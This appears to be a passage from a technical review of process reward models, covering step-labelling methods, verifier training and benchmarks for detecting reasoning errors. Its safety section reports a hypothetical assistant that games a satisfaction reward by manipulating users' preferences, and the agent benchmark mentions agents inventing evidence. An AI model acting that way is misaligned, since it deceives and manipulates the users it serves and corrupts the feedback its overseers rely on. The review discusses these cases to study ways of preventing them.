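For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training. The solution with the highest PRM score had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

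The PRM sometimes identified a correct solution even when the generator rarely produced one. One problem asks for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it in about 0.1% of attempts (roughly two in 1,860), and the PRM gave its highest score to a correct solution.

The PRM also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a solution that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, giving a probability of 1/6. There are ten favourable outcomes, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either one, so the correct probability is 1/3.

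A program graded the selected solutions only by their final answers, so the 78.2% figure measures answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues did not report how many of the right answers came with faulty steps. Their result shows that step scores help find right answers, whereas Uesato and colleagues also measured whether the selected reasoning was sound.

The PRM's advantage extended to new problems. On 234 questions from recent American examinations in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM selected a correct answer from 100 solutions 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

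### A controlled comparison with outcome labels

The large ORM and PRM had learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and came from random sampling, while active learning had filled the PRM's set with wrong answers. To compare the labels fairly, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- **Step labels from the large PRM.** These stop at the first step to which the large PRM gives more than a 20% chance of being negative.
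- **One label per solution from the large PRM.** A solution counts as correct only if every step passes the same test.
- **One label per solution from the answer key.** A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches.

Each small model then chose from 500 solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM and then labels based on the answer key.

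The two kinds of whole-solution label differ mainly because of false positives, which only the large PRM can reject. The difference between step labels and whole-solution labels from the same PRM reflects the value of knowing where the error is.

Lightman and colleagues warn that MATH arguably overstates the problem of false positives, and therefore the weakness of answer-key labels. They consider the large PRM's whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline because these better represent subjects where bad reasoning seldom reaches a right answer, but they leave the choice to the reader. Step labels outperform both baselines, though by a smaller margin against the one they prefer. The step labels also came from a model, which may apply its standards more consistently than people do, so human labels could produce a different gap.

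"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the advantage of process supervision over outcome supervision to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused it to fail. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more is wrong provides little information.

The advantage of step labels seems to conflict with the near tie between the ORM and PRM on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as the data grew. The near tie fits this pattern because Uesato and colleagues had only about 10,000 step labels.

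Later results support the finding in mathematics. Lee and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM from the same base model on PRM800K, and the PRM was better at choosing among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The two performed about equally on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, but a language model had written the step labels for that test, so the result doesn't show how a PRM trained on human labels would have done.

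Human labels don't guarantee an improvement even in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions from a newer generator. The PRM's choices had an average accuracy of 64.9% over seven benchmarks, while majority voting on the same solutions reached 66.2%. The PRM had learned from a GPT-4 model's mistakes, and the newer generator may make different ones.

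### The safety argument for process supervision

Both founding papers also argue that process supervision is safer. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction, which could raise its score by influencing users to want things that are easier to provide. If people instead judged each action on its own merits, the assistant might still influence users' preferences, but its training would not reward it for doing so.

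The drawback of process feedback is that someone has to understand each action well enough to judge it. A program can score a computer chip's layout by power use and area, but judging the individual design decisions takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They also expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more outside mathematics, because a model can raise a satisfaction score by manipulating people more easily than it can reach a right answer through a bad step.

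Lightman and colleagues add that developers may avoid a safer method if it makes a model less capable, a drawback known as an alignment tax. In their experiments the tax was negative, because the method they considered safer also found more right answers. But they used step labels only to train the reward models. They never trained the generator to earn high PRM scores, so their experiments did not test whether this training would make a model reason more safely.

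## Producing step labels without human annotators

Human step labels are expensive, and they can go out of date because newer models may make different mistakes from those already labelled. Annotators also disagree. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench, a test set in which people marked the first error in each solution, were discarded because of low agreement.

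Researchers have therefore looked for ways to derive step labels from something that software can check, which usually means the final answer.

### Labelling a step by what follows it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they give a language model (the completer) the problem and the solution up to that step. The completer writes K different continuations, and a script compares their final answers with the key. If c of the K continuations are right, then

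hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

soft label = c / K.

These are called Monte Carlo step labels because they estimate a probability by random sampling. With K = 8, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained a PRM on the hard labels and used it to choose among 256 DeepSeek-67B solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM picked a correct answer 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting.

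The labels can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a step contains an error but three of the eight continuations still reach the right answer. The completer may have corrected the mistake, never used the faulty result, or made a second mistake that cancelled the first. The hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step, and the soft label is 0.375.

Suppose a step is sound, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer finishes it correctly only 20% of the time. All eight continuations will fail with probability 0.8⁸, so about 17% of such steps get a hard label of 0.

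Sampling more continuations produces fewer false 0s but more false 1s. With K = 32, the sound step would almost never get a 0, but a wrong step with a 5% chance of recovery would get a hard label of 1 about 81% of the time, up from 34% with K = 8. The Math-Shepherd team saw a similar effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more.

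On a yes/no question, a completer that guesses at random will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. Hard labeling would therefore mark nearly every step as correct in a benchmark like Multi-LogiEval.

A Monte Carlo label thus measures a particular completer's chance of eventual success, not whether the step is correct. With a stronger completer, the same step could get a different label. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts this chance is called a value model. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* that Monte Carlo labels essentially turn a PRM into a value model.

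Chen and colleagues trained a single model to score both correctness, using step labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and the chance of success, using separate labels. It averaged 68.3% over three mathematics benchmarks when it chose among a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions by a weighted sum of the two scores, compared with 66.3% for a PRM that scored only correctness. In a separate test of error detection, the correctness PRM did better than a value model on early steps but worse on late ones. This may be because a completer has less room to recover from an error near the end.

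### Finding the first error by binary search

Labelling every step of a 16-step solution with K = 8 takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs fewer. A PRM needs labels only up to the first error, so OmegaPRM uses binary search to find that error without testing every step.

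Take an eight-step solution with a wrong answer whose first error is at step 7:

1. The completer continues from step 4. Two of its eight continuations succeed, so the algorithm treats steps 1 to 4 as correct and searches the second half.
2. It continues from step 6. Four of the eight succeed, so the error must be in step 7 or 8.
3. It continues from step 7. None succeed, so step 7 is the first error.

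This takes 24 continuations instead of 64. In general, for a solution of M steps, the number grows with K log M, compared with KM for testing every step. However, the search assumes that continuations from a step always correctly indicate whether there is an error up to that point. If one continuation from step 4 had recovered from an error in step 2, the algorithm would have marked steps 1 to 4 as correct and looked for the error in the wrong half.

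OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and searches them for errors one at a time. It prioritizes wrong-answer continuations from points where most attempts succeed, because the model could have avoided the mistakes in them. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Binary search reduces the number of continuations only fourfold for a 16-step solution, so much of this 75-fold gain probably comes from reusing continuations.

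To reduce noise, they first had the model attempt each training question 32 times and dropped any question that it always or never solved. If a question is too easy, the model can reach the answer even after a wrong step, and if it is too hard, the model fails even after a correct one.

Luo and colleagues report that their method raised the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a vote, which reached 67.2% without any PRM. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores solved 11 more problems (2.2 percentage points), while using a PRM trained on PRM800K solved two more.

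### Monte Carlo labels against judges and people

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on different kinds of label. The judge labels came from a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which assessed the steps of each solution. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the percentage of sound solutions it passes. The last column shows how often the PRM picked a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

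| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Right answers, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The two middle rows give the fairest comparison, because the Monte Carlo method and the judge labelled the same solutions. PRM800K contains different solutions, which Lightman and colleagues selected for their convincing errors, so its advantage may not come entirely from the human labels.

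Whether judge labels beat Monte Carlo labels depended on problem difficulty. Monte Carlo labels did better on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9) but much worse on olympiad-level problems. On those problems, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels passed only 41% of sound solutions, as one would expect if many sound steps on hard problems had received a 0. By contrast, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 94% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 7% of faulty ones.

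In the last three rows, best-of-8 ranks the label sources in the opposite order from ProcessBench. Best-of-8 evaluation checks only the final answer, so a PRM is not penalized for approving a bad argument that reaches the right answer. The differences are small, and none of these PRMs beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A PRM trained on them detected errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The team also used this filter for the 7-billion-parameter PRM it released, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

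Agreement does not guarantee a correct label, since both methods can miss the same error. The filter may also remove the subtle cases that a PRM most needs to learn. The judge must be a capable model, so the PRM partly learns to copy it. Kamoi and colleagues raise this limitation about model-written labels in general. Zheng and colleagues describe another option, ActPRM, which uses human labels only where the automatic signals are uncertain.

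Studies disagree on whether soft or hard labels are better. Math-Shepherd found little difference. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards, perhaps because the filter removes many wrong steps that had been labelled correct because a continuation happened to reach the right answer.

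They also found that requiring more than one successful continuation made the PRM worse. If four of eight continuations had to succeed, the sound step with a 20% success rate would get a label of 0 about 94% of the time.

### Step scores from the ratio of two models

An implicit PRM learns from final answers, without step labels. Yuan and colleagues proposed the idea in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, and Cui and colleagues used it in PRIME, a reinforcement learning method.

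The developer trains one language model, π, as an ORM and keeps a second, π_ref, fixed. The score for a solution is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to it. Training adjusts π so that solutions with right answers score high and those with wrong answers score low.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token, which the developer can split by step:

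score of step t = β × Σ log [π(token | preceding text) / π_ref(token | preceding text)],

where the sum covers the tokens in step t and β is a scaling constant. If π gives a token a probability of 0.6 and π_ref gives it 0.3, the token adds 0.69β to the score. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, it subtracts 1.39β.

An implicit PRM's step scores add up to its score for the whole solution, and training compares only that total with a label. Training therefore doesn't ensure that the negative scores fall on the faulty step. According to the theory behind the method, the running total of the step scores estimates the expected final outcome, so an implicit PRM is closer to a value model than to a model that checks whether each step is correct.

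In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained an implicit PRM with 4 billion parameters on 197,000 solutions. In best-of-8 selection, it slightly outperformed majority voting, 68.8% to 67.8%. On ProcessBench, it scored 41.5, while the same base model scored 63.8 when simply prompted to judge the steps.

### Labels from formal tools

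FoVer, a method from Kamoi and colleagues, labels steps without using the final answer. Language models write solutions in a formal language, and software then checks whether each step follows from the premises it uses. The Z3 solver checks steps from artificial logic problems, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks steps from proofs about school-level word problems. The dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and each of the two sources supplies half of the total.

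Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so to test one step at a time, the researchers replace the justification of every other step with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof.

A language model translates the word problems into formal statements and sometimes gets them wrong, but the labels remain usable because the PRM only needs to learn whether a step follows. In one example, the formal version nonsensically calculates Simon's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to his current age. Isabelle still correctly accepts the steps that follow from this premise and rejects one that replaces the expression with 83.

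Starting from formal solutions avoids the much harder task of translating ordinary ones. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had a model translate whole solutions into the language of the Coq proof assistant, but this method judged only 2% to 7% of them correctly. Rejecting every solution would have scored higher, so failed translations apparently counted as wrong verdicts. A language model that read the original solutions judged about 90% correctly.

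Kamoi and colleagues used ProcessBench to test whether a PRM trained on FoVer's formal steps can judge ordinary prose. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sound step scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Training raised it from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. Part of the gain may come from learning the task format, since the original models had no training in scoring steps. The gain in choosing among seven solutions was smaller, averaging between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points for logic and mathematics.

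Formal training can also make a PRM too strict. One solution rounded 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for a whole number between 4.2 and that value. The rounding could not affect the answer, but the trained PRM scored the step 0.68. The original model scored it 1.00.

Developers can also use formal checks as a reward without training a PRM. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its steps in a structured format and receives the full reward only if every step passes the formal check.

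### Training a verifier only on its final verdict

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains a verifier that critiques a solution in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. The verifier gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of its step labels.

During training, the algorithm samples several critiques of the same solution and gives each a reward of 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each critique's reward to get that critique's advantage. If six of eight critiques reach the right verdict, the average is 0.75, so each of the six gets an advantage of +0.25 and each of the other two gets −0.75. The algorithm applies the advantage to every token in the critique, including the reasoning and the step labels. If careful checking tends to produce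 right verdicts, training therefore reinforces the checking too.

With only 3,200 solutions, this raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of a version built for longer reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2. A conventional PRM that Fan and colleagues trained from the first model on Monte Carlo labels scored 61.7. That PRM outputs numbers without writing a critique, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

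Training improved the verifier's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to print the labels without reasoning first. Training the same model to solve mathematics problems left its score at 62.8, so better mathematical skill alone does not explain the gain.

Fan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, R what the model has encoded before it starts to reason, and P the verdict's error rate. Then

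I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R),

where I is shared information, H is uncertainty and H_b(P) is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability P, all in bits. Suppose that the model initially has no idea whether the answer is right (1 bit), its final verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels fully determine the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the step labels.

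But that information could be only that an error exists somewhere. The inequality does not show that the verifier can locate the error, so the case for TIPS depends on the experiments.

In those experiments, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to recognise bad solutions without finding the faults. Gains were also smaller, at 2.5 to 5.4 points, on tasks where an AI agent uses tools, because an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step. In mathematics, two annotators checked 60 of the verifier's critiques and found that 47 identified the first error correctly, but only 38 of those also explained it accurately.

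### Costs and typical errors

| Method | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | K continuations per step, or fewer with binary search | Approves wrong steps that the completer can recover from; rejects sound steps in hard problems |
| Implicit PRM | An outcome label for each solution, and two models to run when scoring | Places the blame on the wrong step |
| Formal tools | A solution in formal language and a software check of each step | Labels are accurate, but the PRM can be too strict with ordinary prose |
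| TIPS | Reinforcement learning, then a written critique (about 1,800 tokens in one test) for each solution it scores | Reaches the right verdict without finding the fault |

Monte Carlo labels, implicit PRMs and TIPS require problems with known outcomes, while FoVer requires problems that a model can state formally. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need further adaptation for open-ended tasks. A language-model judge can label steps in a legal argument or a policy analysis, but without an answer key or a proof checker, people would still have to check how often its labels are right.

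## How step-level verifiers are tested and how well they do

The Qwen team's comparison showed that a PRM can be good at picking right answers but poor at finding errors. A direct test of error detection needs solutions in which people have marked the faulty steps. The verifier reads the solutions without the marks, and its score depends on how often its judgments match them.

### Scores and written critiques

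Researchers test two main kinds of verifier this way. A conventional PRM outputs a number for each step, and a step below a chosen threshold counts as faulty. A written-critique verifier writes out its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict, which the PRM survey by Zheng and colleagues describes as "think" and then "judge". In *ScalePRM* (2025), the output of such a verifier for a solution with n steps has the form

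(τ₁, v₁), (τ₂, v₂), …, (τₙ, vₙ), y,

where τ is the reasoning about a step, v is the verdict on that step and y is a final yes-or-no verdict.

One solution looks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Its second step correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but its third step uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos(−28°). A conventional PRM might give the third step a score of 0.3, with no explanation. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted to act as a critic, tested the rule with θ = 30°, found that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and correctly identified the third step as the first error.

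Developers also train models to write critiques. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) presents ThinkPRM, which checks a solution in a long chain of thought and can reason for longer when given more computation. The verifier in *GenPRM* (2025) also writes and runs code before judging each step. For the cosine problem, code could show that cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) is about +0.88. GenPRM learned from only 23,000 examples, and with extra computation its 7-billion-parameter version outperformed a conventional PRM ten times its size.

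A conventional PRM generates no text, so scoring a step takes about as much compute as reading it. Writing a critique can take far more. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 checked 1,860 steps of difficult mathematics and wrote about 1,560 tokens per step, at just over four cents a step. Smaller models write much less on easier problems. Compute estimates in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) imply about 150 tokens per step for an 8-billion-parameter model.

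### ProcessBench and its F1 score

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models wrote the solutions, and experts marked the first faulty step in each one or judged the whole solution correct. The verifier has the same task, and it gets no credit for flagging a faulty solution if it names the wrong step.

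The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × a_faulty × a_sound / (a_faulty + a_sound),

where a_faulty is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and a_sound is the share of sound solutions it passes. A verifier that passes everything has accuracies of 0% and 100%, so its F1 is 0. One that gets 50% of faulty solutions and 90% of sound ones right scores 2 × 50 × 90 / 140, or about 64. An ordinary average would give these two verifiers 50 and 70.

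ProcessBench's use of the name F1 can mislead, because F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported errors that are correct, and it depends on how common errors are. The ProcessBench score does not depend on how common errors are, so it is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in practice. If only 10 of 100 solutions were faulty, the verifier with a score of 64 would locate five of the errors and wrongly reject nine of the 90 sound solutions.

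These are some of the original results on OlympiadBench, in percent:

| Verifier | Right step named in faulty solutions | Sound solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 32.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, prompted | 2.1 | 99.1 | 4.1 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 15.0 | 71.1 | 24.8 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 35.7 | 87.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 45.8 | 58.4 | 51.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.2 |

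Of the two weakest verifiers, one rejects almost everything and the other accepts almost everything. GPT-4o and the PRM trained on PRM800K have nearly the same F1, but the PRM is better for keeping sound solutions, since it rejected only 13% of them while GPT-4o rejected about 42%.

Most PRMs of the time scored below the best prompted general models, especially on hard problems. A PRM from Skywork dropped from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while GPT-4o dropped from 79.2 to 53.5. Choosing the best threshold for each set raised the Skywork PRM's Omni-MATH score only to 23.1, so the threshold was not the main problem. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores to training on Monte Carlo step labels.

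Labels based on final answers can mark a faulty step as correct if it still leads to the right answer. Such steps were common on the hard problems. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A verifier that checked only final answers would therefore miss many more faulty solutions on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH than on GSM8K.

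PRMs have since caught up with many general models on ProcessBench. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 78.3 for the best PRM, 83.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 72.7 for GPT-5.5, or 80.1 with extended reasoning. All of these are below o1-mini's 2024 average of 87.9. The prompts may have differed, and mistakes in the human labels may limit how high a good verifier can score, so the benchmark probably no longer separates the best verifiers well. The paper does not test the leading models of late 2026, which might do better.

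### Which kinds of error verifiers miss

A ProcessBench score does not show which kinds of error a verifier misses. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, addressed this by taking correct solutions from PRM800K and having GPT-4o insert particular faults. Their benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels in nine categories:

- **Simplicity:** redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- **Soundness:** false claims, contradictions between steps, rules from the wrong domain, and false claims that the solution states with great confidence.
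- **Sensitivity:** missing conditions, subtly altered statements, and alternative correct solutions.

The last category in PRMBench contains no errors. It tests whether a verifier accepts several valid ways to reach an answer, so the benchmark has eight types of error and one control.

People scored 83.8 on the benchmark's combined measure, compared with 68.8 for the best model, Gemini-2-Thinking, and 68.2 for the best PRM. That PRM scored 78.6 on confident false claims but only 50.4 on redundancy. The low redundancy score is unsurprising because most PRMs learn to accept any correct step, even a redundant one.

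Inserted faults let researchers compare error types, but they may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to 8,163 test cases involving images. The strongest PRMs that can process images identified errors with only about 30% accuracy.

### Olympiad solutions by stronger models

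*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used natural errors by much stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which required a proof or another open-ended response. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, and the project took more than 500 hours. A step failed if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. In total, 780 steps failed, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

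The benchmark's three tasks are to label every step, judge whether the whole solution is correct, and identify the first error. Pandit and colleagues score all three with the ProcessBench formula and call the result balanced F1 to distinguish it from ordinary F1.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
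| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

A balanced F1 means little unless the task is known, because the same verifier can score 86 on one task and 70 on another, and the chance level also differs between tasks. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing, which is right for yes/no verdicts. When the task is to find the first error in solutions of nine or ten steps, a guesser who passed half of the solutions and named a random step in the rest would locate only about 5% of first errors and have a balanced F1 of about 10. A first-error score of 37 is therefore poor but well above chance.

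Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding first errors on ProcessBench, more than twice its score on this benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and only 2.5 on this benchmark. The weaker prompted models failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equation held for every input but had proved it for only one. The human annotators rejected the step, but the open-weight verifier Seed-OSS-36B marked it correct without mentioning the gap.

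The wording of the task also affects scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 when it had to label every step and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6.

Wang, Singh and colleagues later tested newer models on labelling every step. GPT-5.4 reached a balanced F1 of 83.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5. The strongest PRMs had scored between about 35 and 60 in the original study. About 82% of the steps that Opus flagged were faulty, but it flagged only 62.5% of the faulty steps. With the benchmark's original, simpler prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than GPT-5's 85.8.

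### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A verifier can reject a bad proof because of a mistake that the proof does not contain. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested for this with 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that are easy to repair. They read each proof to the end because the first error is often minor, and stopping there could miss a fatal one.

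The verifier must decide whether a proof is valid and explain why. It receives two scores, both balanced F1. The "rough" score uses only its yes/no verdict. For the stricter score, another language model compares the verifier's explanation and the error location it gives with the experts' notes. That model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejected for the right reasons (%) | Rough score | Strict score |
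|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The best verifiers have strict scores of about 62 to 65. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete explanation for about a quarter of its correct rejections. This matters most when someone uses the explanation to repair a proof, because they could change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

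A model can write proofs well and still check them poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs, but it accepted more than 60% of invalid ones. Pandit and colleagues had earlier found that verifiers ranked in roughly the same order as their ability to solve hard problems. Both findings can be true if solving ability is necessary for good verification but not sufficient.

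### Longer chains, other subjects and agents

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces DeltaBench, which tests verifiers on the long chains that reasoning models write. It has 1,236 examples from science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. In tests by Wang, Singh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 on DeltaBench, about 15 points below its score on Hard2Verify. The benchmarks differ in subject as well as length, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

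LSR-Ben uses the ProcessBench task outside mathematics. It has 3,595 solutions, divided among four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Scores are much lower than on ProcessBench:

| Verifier | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average | LSR-Ben deductive logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
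| VersaPRM, 8B | 51.5 | 34.1 | 11.3 |

The deductive problems come from FOLIO and are the closest in this set to Multi-LogiEval. Every model in the table does worse on them than on its average for the benchmark, though Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B does only slightly worse. Their solutions are also the longest, averaging 21 steps, which makes it harder to identify exactly the right step. VersaPRM, which was trained on several subjects, beat most mathematics PRMs of similar size on LSR-Ben despite its low ProcessBench score.

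Sun and colleagues also found that the four best PRMs missed the first error in an average of 52.7% of faulty solutions and flagged an earlier, sound step in 22.7%. For the four best general models, the figures were 26.6% and 28.6%. GPT-5.5 flagged a sound step before the first error unusually often, in 41.7% of faulty solutions. PRMs were worst at detecting false background knowledge, missing about two thirds of such errors. A PRM trained on mathematical solutions may lack the relevant knowledge of biology.

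Errors by AI agents, which use tools such as search engines and command lines, can be harder to undo than errors in a proof. An agent might delete a file or send an email to the wrong person. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 actions from 1,000 agent runs:

- **+1:** the action is correct and makes progress.
- **0:** the action is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
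- **−1:** the action is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence or repeating a failed command.

A mistake gets −1, and so does every action that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. Necessary exploration gets 0, so it doesn't count as an error.

The best verifier, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the labels (ordinary accuracy, not balanced F1) and located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. Judging by the published label shares, a verifier that gave every action +1 would match about 63% of the labels. Several open-weight models did worse, including Llama-3.3-70B at 54.4%. Actions with the label 0 were the hardest to recognise, and verifiers often gave them +1. Whether a search was useful may not become clear until later in a run.

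### Making a verifier stricter or more lenient

Much of the difference between verifiers is in how readily they accept a step. In a conventional PRM, a developer can adjust this by moving the threshold. A higher threshold catches more faulty steps but also rejects more sound ones.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect on a written-critique verifier. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on first errors in Hard2Verify. With a basic prompt, it located 12.8% of them and passed 94.0% of sound solutions. When prompted to be more critical, it located 18.0% and passed 78.6%. Balanced F1 rose from 22.4 to 29.1, but the verifier rejected more than three times as many sound solutions.

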